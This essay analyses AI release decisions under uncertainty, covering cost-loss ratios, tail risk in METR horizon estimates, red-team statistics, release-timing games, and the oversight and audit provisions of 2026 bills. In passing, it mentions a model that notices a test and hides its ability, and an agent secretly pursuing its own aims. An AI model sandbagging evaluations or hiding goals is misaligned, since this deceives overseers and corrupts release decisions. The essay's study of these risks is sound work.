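The conclusion about public access is more robust. Even if the calculation started from the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, the extra harm would be about $2.3 billion. The conclusion also holds if AI helps defenders substantially, which Anterola and colleagues leave out of the main figure. If defenders prevented 75% of the extra harm from phishing and other common attacks, $30.7 billion would remain. The researchers describe their inputs as illustrative and don't offer the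 calculation as a release rule. But it shows that people can disagree about the size of a loss and still agree on the decision. A developer can check whether the decision would change by repeating the calculation across the whole range of plausible figures.

### When the loss is extreme

As *L* grows, the cost-loss ratio approaches zero and the relevant quantile moves into the far end of the distribution, where the assumed shape begins to matter. A power law also fits METR's central estimate and upper bound exactly. Under it, the chance of exceeding *h* hours is 0.5 × (4.8/*h*)^2.07 for any *h* above 4.8.

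| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, log-normal | Chance of exceeding it, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 25% | 17% |
| 16 hours | 5% | 4% |
| 40 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 100 hours | 0.002% | 0.09% |

At 8 and 16 hours, the two curves lead to the same decisions for both ratios in the example. At 100 hours, their probabilities differ by a factor of nearly 50. If crossing that threshold could cause a preventable loss 10,000 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should add them when the chance of crossing it is above 0.01%. The developer would therefore add them under the power law but not under the log-normal curve, and METR's interval gives no reason to prefer either curve.

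If the loss has no upper limit, the calculation can fail. For example, if the loss grew with the cube of the horizon, its expected value would be finite under the log-normal curve but infinite under the power law. An infinite expected loss would justify any precaution, however burdensome. It couldn't help a developer choose between two precautions that each left some chance of disaster, because the expected loss would still be infinite with either one. Capping the loss makes its expected value finite, but the decision may then depend on the cap chosen.

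Testing can rarely determine such small probabilities. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers evaluators who try to provoke harmful responses and get none. Suppose they want to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 100 from half that rate, begin with even odds, and regard an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. They would need 915 harmless responses in a row to justify release. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 they would need 92,097, and for 1 in 100,000 about 921,000, far above the 100,000 trials that Kaur takes as a practical limit. These figures assume independent trials, so a thousand variations on one prompt would provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

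### Expected loss, worst cases and fixed limits

Minimising expected loss means weighting each possible loss by its probability, so a small chance of great harm affects the decision without automatically settling it. This rule also gives the lowest average loss over many decisions, but that advantage matters less to a developer, who makes few releases and may not be able to make up for a catastrophe later.

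The main objection to using expected loss is that nobody can supply the numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, because it struggles with public goods and with harms that are hard to quantify. A defender of expected loss can reply that a developer's decision implies numbers even if the developer gives none. If it skips the safeguards when the chance of crossing the threshold is 25%, it is acting as if the preventable loss were at most four times their cost. Other people can dispute that figure more easily once it is written down. This is a good answer to a developer who won't quantify anything, but it doesn't make an invented loss figure reliable.

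Someone who distrusts the probabilities can plan for the worst case. The crudest way is to add safeguards whenever *L* is greater than *C*, however unlikely the loss. *Value of forecasts in planning under uncertainty* (Gatsis, Topcu and Pappas, 2015) proposes a milder version and applies it to wind-power bids. It treats a forecast as a set of limits on the true distribution, then chooses the decision with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution within those limits.

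For Opus 4.5, suppose the developer accepts only that the horizon has a 50% chance of exceeding 4.8 hours and a 2.5% chance of exceeding 20.4 hours. The least favourable distribution puts all the probability between those values just below 20.4 hours. The chance of exceeding 16 hours is then 50% instead of 5%, so the developer adds safeguards at both thresholds, whether its ratio is 0.10 or 0.02.

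This method may be far too cautious, and it is unclear which distributions the developer should include. Withholding a model also has a worst case, such as an attack that the model would have helped defenders stop. Better evidence makes the method less pessimistic. If evaluators established that the chance of exceeding 12.4 hours was only 10%, the worst-case chance of exceeding 16 hours would fall from 50% to 10%, and a developer with a ratio of 0.10 would no longer have a reason to add safeguards. Gatsis and colleagues also show how to find the refinement of a forecast that would most improve the guaranteed result. These improvements don't extend to the extreme tail, because evaluators can't obtain the evidence there.

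Other industries set fixed limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Such a limit protects people who bear the risk without sharing the benefits, since a developer can't use large profits to justify putting them in more danger.

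But meeting a limit can require very expensive precautions for a tiny improvement, and the limit is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model meets it. The gap between the two nuclear figures partly solves the first problem. In that range, a safety principle common in such industries requires operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, taking cost into account. The second problem is harder to solve for AI. If a regulator allowed at most a 1% chance that a model's horizon was above 40 hours, Opus 4.5 would pass under either curve. If it allowed at most a 0.01% chance that the horizon was above 100 hours, the model would pass under one curve and fail under the other.

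Some developers instead compare a new model's risk with that of an earlier or competing model. This is easier to assess, but small increases compound. If ten successive models are each 10% riskier than the one before, no single increase looks large, but the tenth model is about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

For harms that fall mainly on outsiders, it is sensible to set a fixed upper limit on risk and use expected loss to guide decisions below it. This works only if evaluators can check the limit. For the most extreme harms, expected loss and fixed limits both depend on tail probabilities that nobody can verify. Worst-case planning avoids this problem but discards most of the information in the forecast.

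### More options than release or safeguards

Developers can also offer a model to vetted customers first, or delay it. Suppose the total expected loss from a model above the threshold is $600 million, including the $500 million that safeguards would prevent. The table adds these two options, with all figures invented and in millions of dollars.

| Option | Certain cost | Expected loss if the model is above the threshold |
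|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0 | 600 |
| Release to vetted customers first | 4 | 250 |
| Release to everyone with safeguards | 10 | 100 |
| Delay | 60 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that the model is above the threshold, the expected cost of vetted access is $(4 + 250*p*) million, and the expected costs of the other options are calculated the same way. Unrestricted release is cheapest when *p* is below 1.1%, vetted access from 1.1% to 4%, safeguards from 4% to 50%, and delay above 50%. When unrestricted release and safeguards were the only two options, they broke even at 2%. At that chance, each has an expected cost of $12 million, compared with $9 million for vetted access.

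A single quantile is no longer enough, because each of the three cut-offs needs its own. The developer could ask for the 0.5, 0.96 and 0.989 quantiles, but asking for the probability of crossing the threshold would be simpler.

These costs don't account for whether the developer can reverse its decision. A developer that hosts a model can withdraw access, but once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall the copies. A fair comparison would therefore include the loss of that option in the cost of publishing the weights.

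*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposal for companies that deploy AI in their own business, uses two thresholds for each measure of performance. A system reliably above the higher threshold can go into wide use, while a system between the two needs extra review or a narrower role. If the confidence interval contains both thresholds, the proposal calls for more testing before a verdict. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 contains both 8 and 16 hours, so a similar rule for dangerous abilities with those thresholds would also call for more testing. Whether more testing is worthwhile depends on what it costs and what the developer would do with the result.

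### What one more test is worth

The most that any test could be worth is the value of learning for certain whether the model is above the threshold. Without the test, a developer choosing between release with and without safeguards pays the smaller of *C* and *pL*. With perfect information, it pays *C* only when the model is above the threshold, which costs *pC* on average. The test is therefore worth at most

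min(*C*, *pL*) − *pC*.

The table shows this calculation for Opus 4.5, with safeguards that cost $10 million. The last column is for an imperfect test that flags 90% of models above the threshold and 10% of those below it. Values are in millions of dollars.

| Threshold | Preventable loss | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 100 | Add safeguards | 7.5 | 4.6 |
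| 8 hours | 500 | Add safeguards | 7.5 | 0 |
| 16 hours | 100 | No safeguards | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 16 hours | 500 | Add safeguards | 9.5 | 6.0 |

These values have to cover the cost of the test and of any delay it causes. If waiting for the result costs $2 million a week, even the perfect test isn't worth a five-week delay in any of the four cases.

The imperfect test is worthless in the second row because no result would change the decision. A clean result lowers the chance that the model is above 8 hours from 25% to 3.5%, but a developer with a ratio of 0.02 would still add safeguards. Two independent tests of the same kind would be worth $4.9 million together because two clean results would lower the chance to 0.4%, but a developer who judged each test separately might never run the first.

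Kaur uses the same detection rates to describe a campaign in which skilled testers adapt their prompts as they go. A clean result from one such campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Fixed prompts would have to number in the thousands to do the same if the harm rate were 1 in 1,000. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the testers send. To know that the campaign catches 90% of dangerous models, the testers must also have tried it on models known to have the dangerous ability. If a model notices the test and hides its ability, the real detection rate is lower.

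### When the decision changes the risk

The time-horizon example avoids one difficulty because it forecasts ability, which a release doesn't change. The difficulty still affects *L*, because the harm that safeguards prevent depends on how other people respond to the safeguards.

Attackers who can't use one model may find another. Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a restricted model, while ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. If both groups find the model equally useful, releasing it now would therefore add more to the defenders' expected capability at the one-year mark than to the attackers'. If attackers instead take five years on average and defenders eight months, release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected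 capability as to the defenders'.

Neither case settles whether to release the model. Less capable attackers may have no substitute, so an open release would give them the model's full benefit. Experts can remove safeguards from published weights, but those safeguards can still deter less capable attackers. A forecaster who predicts harm from "attackers" as a single group would miss that a restriction stops some of them and only inconveniences others.

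A competitor's release can also make safeguards less valuable. Suppose safeguards would prevent a loss of $500 million if every developer had them, but a competitor is about to release a similar model without them. If attackers could carry out 80% of the attacks with the competitor's model, the first developer's safeguards would prevent only $100 million of the loss. Its cost-loss ratio would rise from 0.02 to 0.10, even if it cares about everyone's losses equally, and at the 16-hour threshold the safeguards would no longer be worth their cost. Every developer could reason this way and leave out safeguards that would have been worthwhile if all developers had adopted them.

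Conditional forecasts help only if they include rivals' responses to the developer's decision. Rivals are harder to forecast than the wind because they may be watching the same forecasts and trying to predict what the developer will do.

### Release timing as a game

Several studies from 2026 model these responses directly. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a developer chooses how long to give defenders a new model before attackers can use it. Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. In the paper's model, giving both sides better AI at the same time makes attacks more frequent and barely helps defenders. When defenders have Mythos Preview and attackers remain one generation behind, attack frequency falls from 0.34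 to 0.26.

Early access was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on the model. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was about 168 days with two vulnerabilities to fix but half that with one, so the duration isn't a reliable guide. The researchers also set the cost of delay at a level where a limited head start could be optimal, and took the models' abilities from a panel of AI-simulated experts. Early access does have some practical support, as Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

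A head start is useful only if attackers can't get a comparable model in the meantime. Commey calculates the chance that defenders finish first. If defenders take about five months on average and attackers take the 1.05 years assumed earlier, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders take two years and attackers three months, it succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely adds almost nothing. Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best under some of them. Permanently controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when the assumptions varied over narrow ranges and in 32.3% when they varied over wide ones, so even a comparison this thorough can't determine which policy a developer should choose.

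Other models concern the pace of development, which determines the release decisions developers will face. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy the prospects of all. When they race, they pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this stage to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

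The 75% and the 18 months are assumptions from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose the assumed racing speed. The model therefore illustrates how competition could cause a dangerous race without showing that it does. In the model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace, but real publication is delayed and incomplete.

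*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Once the leading firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Both firms race if the danger is low enough, but if it is high enough, fear of losing those profits leads them to hold back without any outside rule. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities for longer, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

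The firms in this model know how dangerous their technology is. Real firms would have to rely on forecasts, so a credible warning could make them slow down and prevent the predicted disaster. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and restraint are both stable at intermediate levels of danger, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. In that range, two forecasters could agree completely about what the AI models can do and still give very different probabilities of disaster, because they disagree about what the firms expect of each other.

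## Who should give the probability and who should set the cut-off

Fudenberg and Koh's firms need someone to forecast how dangerous their technology is, and in practice the forecaster is often one of the firms. An AI developer usually runs many of the tests on its own model, estimates the risk, decides whether to release the model and earns the revenue if it does. A wind trader also makes the decision and earns the profit, but usually buys the forecast from someone else.

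### Buying a wind forecast

The International Energy Agency's wind programme has a recommended practice for choosing a forecast provider. The user first works out what the forecasts are for, then designs a trial. Competing providers forecast the same sites, and the user scores them with measures that reflect what errors would cost in that use.

Möhrlen and colleagues report considerable evidence that users often fail to get the full value of their forecasts. They attribute this to users who specify the wrong objectives, rely on a badly designed trial, choose measures that don't reflect how errors affect them, or supply poor data from the wind farm. Users in a hurry often fall back on average absolute or squared errors because these are simple, although they seldom reflect what a forecast is worth to that user (Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues, 2019, *Expert Group Report on Recommended Practices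 for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions*).

A worked example in the practice shows why the purpose has to come first. It compares two versions of a wind-speed forecast for a weather station on the Danish coast, one with a 5 km grid and one with a 15 km grid. For 6 to 11 hours ahead, the fine grid had the better CRPS (1.140 against 1.159). Over the full 48 hours, the coarse grid was better (1.093 against 1.124), partly because its makers had tuned it for day-ahead forecasts. The differences are small, but someone correcting imbalances during the day should prefer the fine grid, while someone bidding for the next day should probably prefer the coarse one.

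Using a separate provider doesn't guarantee honesty. The 2019 report warns that if nobody enforces delivery times, a provider can submit forecasts late and use newer data, or even wait for the outcome, and that such cheating is "not that uncommon". If missing forecasts carry no penalty, a provider can also skip the hours that look hard to predict. But these providers cheat to get a better score and have no reason to favor forecasting calm over strong wind. The user can stop most of the cheating with deadlines and penalties for missing forecasts.

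### When the forecaster wants a particular answer

An AI developer may gain from a low risk estimate even if it is inaccurate, and a proper scoring rule does little to counter that incentive.

Suppose a policy requires safeguards costing $10 million whenever the chance that a model is above a threshold exceeds 10%, and the developer's evaluators believe the chance is 11%. Suppose also that a regulator will fine the developer $1 million times its Brier score once it is known whether the model is above the threshold. Reporting 10% instead of 11% raises the expected fine by $1 million × 0.01², or $100, but saves the developer the $10 million for safeguards. To remove the financial incentive to misreport, the regulator would have to multiply the Brier score by at least $100 billion.

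The penalty for shading is so small because a proper score changes very little near the honest report. A wind trader also gains little by shading a forecast slightly, because the bid changes only slightly. With a cut-off, a developer can gain much more from a tiny misreport, because it can reverse the decision. Outsiders would also struggle to notice. If the true risk were 11% every time and the developer always reported 10%, it would take about 5,500 resolved forecasts for the expected evidence against the developer's forecasts to reach a factor of 20.

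This can happen without anyone lying. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from about 7 to 12 hours across METR's alternative analyses. If the threshold were 8 hours, whoever chose the analysis would also decide whether the model crosses it, and a developer who hopes for one result may sincerely find the arguments for it more convincing.

Having an outsider estimate the probability also has a drawback, because the developer knows far more about its model than anyone else. METR could assess Anthropic's August 2026 claims about automated research only because Anthropic gave it unpublished data. Without that kind of access, an independent forecaster might be unbiased but still make worse forecasts than the developer.

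### What "below the threshold" leaves out

An honest developer's verdict can still be of little use to others. In the earlier example, a model's 50% time horizon has a median estimate of 12 hours and a 5% chance of exceeding 60 hours. The developer tolerates a 20% chance of error and announces that the model is below its 40-hour threshold. The table adds three other users, with invented costs, who all accept the developer's estimate.

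| User | Threshold that matters to them | Cost-loss ratio | Chance that the model is above it | Should they take precautions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 40 hours | 0.20 | 11% | No |
| Another laboratory with a similar model and cheaper safeguards | 40 hours | 0.10 | 11% | Yes |
| A regulator | 40 hours | 0.05 | 11% | Yes |
| A bank deciding what the model may access | 20 hours | 0.25 | 30% | Yes |

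If these users hear only "below the threshold", they can't redo the decision with their own costs. Stating the tolerance helps a little, because they then know that the chance of exceeding 40 hours is at most 20%. Anyone who uses the same threshold and accepts a 20% chance or higher can adopt the verdict. The laboratory and the regulator accept less risk than that, so they still don't know what to do. The bank learns almost nothing, because it uses a different threshold.

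Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers' policies call for stopping at a capability threshold, while others call for more safeguards. They also find that developers often leave out a safety margin. As a result, regulators and customers have trouble understanding both the risks and the developers' choices.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer in this position, a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The company has to judge whether the agent might secretly pursue aims of its own. It needs a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The developer's release decision can't settle whether the agent is safe for this use, since the developer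 knows nothing about the robots. Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own, but that developers don't currently make these available.

### The case for a single number

Single values are useful when somebody has to make a promise. The Nordic electricity market couldn't settle a bid of "somewhere between 4 and 16 MWh", so the owner names one figure and pays for deviations from it. Laws also benefit from definite numbers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer can tell beforehand whether its model will exceed that number, and a court can check. If the bill applied to "probably dangerous" models instead, every case could start with an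 argument about what that meant.

A distribution can also leave a developer more discretion. Suppose a developer publishes an 11% chance that its model is above a threshold, with no rule for responding to it. The developer can call 11% low and release the model, or call it high and withhold the model, without breaking a promise. A developer that has promised to act once its central estimate reaches 40 hours is easier to hold to that promise.

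Central estimates are also less sensitive to judgements that outsiders can't check. In the example, the 0.9 quantile is 42 hours, so a developer that tolerates a 10% chance of error has to act. If the evaluators had given a 5% chance of exceeding 56 hours instead of 60, the 0.9 quantile would have been just below the 40-hour threshold and the developer wouldn't have had to act. Few outsiders could show which figure was right. The change wouldn't affect a rule based on the median, because the median would have to more than triple to reach the threshold.

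The first two arguments support single-valued commitments, which don't require single-valued forecasts. The wind-farm owner bids one number even when the bid is derived from a density. A promise to act if the 0.9 quantile reaches 40 hours is as definite as the same promise about the median. The developer had too much discretion because it had no rule, and publishing less information wouldn't have fixed that.

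The third argument is harder to answer, because any rule based on a high quantile depends on judgements about the tail. But a rule based on the median avoids those judgements only by ignoring the tail, where most of the danger may be. For a developer whose safeguards cost a tenth of the loss they prevent, the median is a stable but wrong basis for the decision. It seems better to have someone without a stake in the decision estimate the tail, and to publish enough for readers to see when a verdict depends on that estimate.

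Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that numerical scores are easier to compare and combine, but warn that they can hide uncertainty and look more precise than the evidence justifies. Established risk-management standards don't require a single value.

### A few quantiles and a verdict

In one compromise, an evaluator publishes a few quantiles, as Cotra did, and the developer publishes a verdict with its tolerance. For the example model, the evaluator might publish these figures.

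| Quantile | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 hours |
| 0.8 | 27 hours |
| 0.9 | 42 hours |
| 0.95 | 60 hours |

The developer would add that it judges the model to be below 40 hours, tolerating a 20% chance of error. Readers who only want the verdict can stop there. The other laboratory tolerates 10%, so it looks up the 0.9 quantile, finds 42 hours and takes precautions. The regulator does the same with the 0.95 quantile. The bank needs the 0.75 quantile, which isn't in the table. The bank knows only that it lies between 12 and 27 hours, but interpolating gives about 24, above the bank's threshold of 20.

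This table would not help a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.001. The evaluator could add a 0.999 quantile, but it would mostly reflect the assumed shape of the distribution. If the evaluator leaves it out, that user can at least see that the evidence doesn't extend that far into the tail.

Someone still has to choose the tolerance, preferably before seeing the results, because a developer who chooses it afterwards can pick whichever value gives the verdict it wants. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. An AI regulator could likewise set the tolerance and leave the estimates to people who know more about the models.

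### Who checks the developer now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves both the estimate and the decision with the company. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and its executives approve it. Anthropic says it will work towards comprehensive outside review, but for now it promises this only when a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request such a review.

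The rules for choosing reviewers directly address the risk that a reviewer has a stake in the verdict. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on companies like Anthropic continuing to work with it. The Trust has to approve the choice. Reviewers see a report with almost no redactions. Apart from confidential information, they can publish anything, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

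The conditions for a compulsory review are weaker. Williams and Freund call them narrow and say that Anthropic will meanwhile be "grading its own homework". A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model does not cross it, Anthropic can therefore also avoid the review that might have corrected the mistake.

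Anthropic has gone further than its policy's minimum. METR reviewed the automated research sections of both 2026 Risk Reports before Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold. Now that it has, the policy calls for at least one disinterested outside expert to review its Risk Reports.

These reviews only partly separate the two roles. The reviewer comments on the reasoning, states disagreements and recommends ways to reduce the risk, but doesn't have to give a probability and can't stop a release. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but doesn't judge whether its decisions were right.

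Outside review would also achieve little if the decision-makers didn't understand the analysis. Barrett and colleagues worry that developers now work so fast, and generate so many documents with AI, that a safety case is no longer evidence that anyone understands the system. They propose that the decision-maker write a short statement of what they understand, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. The decision-maker would have to be able to explain the safety argument, use it to reason and make predictions, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for the robotics company and devised tests of understanding, but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

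Their method also involves checking whether each simplification in a safety argument is "true enough" for the decision at hand. "Below 40 hours" might be true enough for the developer but not for the bank. More basically, Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies. They worry that a tidy argument about AI may create false confidence because it can't rule out risks nobody has thought of.

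### Audits that the developer pays for

Lawmakers are starting to require outside checks. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says independent audits are the main feature that distinguishes Illinois's SB 315 from similar laws in California and New York. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the annual audits begin in 2028.

The FRONTIER Act would go further, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as still pending in a House committee. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, points out that the bill would treat developers differently by size. For large developers, an auditor would check compliance with the developer's own safety framework. Only very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their practices were adequate. An auditor who checks only compliance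 takes the developer's tolerance for error as given. If the framework tolerates a 20% chance of error, the developer passes by following it, unless the government's minimum requirements for frameworks prohibit that tolerance.

The verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is close to the expected-loss rule. But the developer would still decide whether to release the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, questions whether companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems should be the ones to weigh the benefits against the risk. It credits the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment.

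Verifiers would have their own incentives. Under the bill, a verifier loses its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Needless warnings are not grounds for losing a licence, so verifiers have a reason to warn too often. They also have a reason to be lenient, because developers hire them. These two pressures may not cancel out.

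A rival draft, which Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October, has no licences. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft allows developers to pay evaluators only if the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rule removes the most direct incentive to give a favourable result, but an evaluator that hopes to be rehired still has a reason to give one.

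### The burden of proof as a cut-off

Both bills would let the government block a model under some conditions. The burden of proof then acts as a cut-off, even if no probability appears in the law.

Let *a* be the cost of blocking a model that is safe, and *b* the cost of failing to block one that is dangerous. In the cost-loss rule, *a* corresponds to *C* and *a* + *b* to *L*, so blocking is the better choice when the probability *p* that the model is dangerous satisfies

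*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If blocking a safe model is as bad as failing to block a dangerous one, the cut-off for blocking is a 50% probability that the model is dangerous. If failing to block a dangerous model is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, the cut-off is 10%.

Under a legal standard, one side must instead prove its case with some level of confidence, *s*. If the government has to prove danger, it can block the model when *p* is above *s*, but if the developer has to prove safety, the government can block it when *p* is above 1 − *s*. When *s* is 90%, the cut-offs are 90% and 10% respectively, so a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous would stay available under the first rule but could be blocked under the second, even if everyone agreed about the evidence. If the standard is "more likely than not", both cut-offs are about 50%, so it hardly matters who bears the burden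 of proof.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. Requiring less evidence for the provisional order is reasonable, since a short suspension does less harm if it proves unnecessary and gives the government time to investigate.

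Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim reports that the court must consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't also instruct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A court that gives full weight to *a* but too little to *b* will set the cut-off too high.

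The omission may matter less than it seems. Stanciuc reports that the court could act only against an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, so the judge would know the stakes were high. There is also a good argument for a demanding standard, since an official who can suspend a model on weak evidence might do so for political reasons. That danger should be counted in *a*. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

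Both bills use words such as "foreseeable" and "imminent" for the risk, so a court would have to decide how likely the harm must be. No fixed threshold could suit every case. Suppose blocking a model for a few months costs $100 million. By the cost-loss rule, a court should block it when the chance of a preventable $1 billion loss is above 10%, or when the chance of a preventable $100 billion loss is above 0.1%. Under a "more likely than not" standard, the model would stay available in both cases until the chance passed 50%. A law could require less certainty as the possible loss grew, but courts would then have to rule on probabilities like 0.1%, which evaluators can rarely establish.
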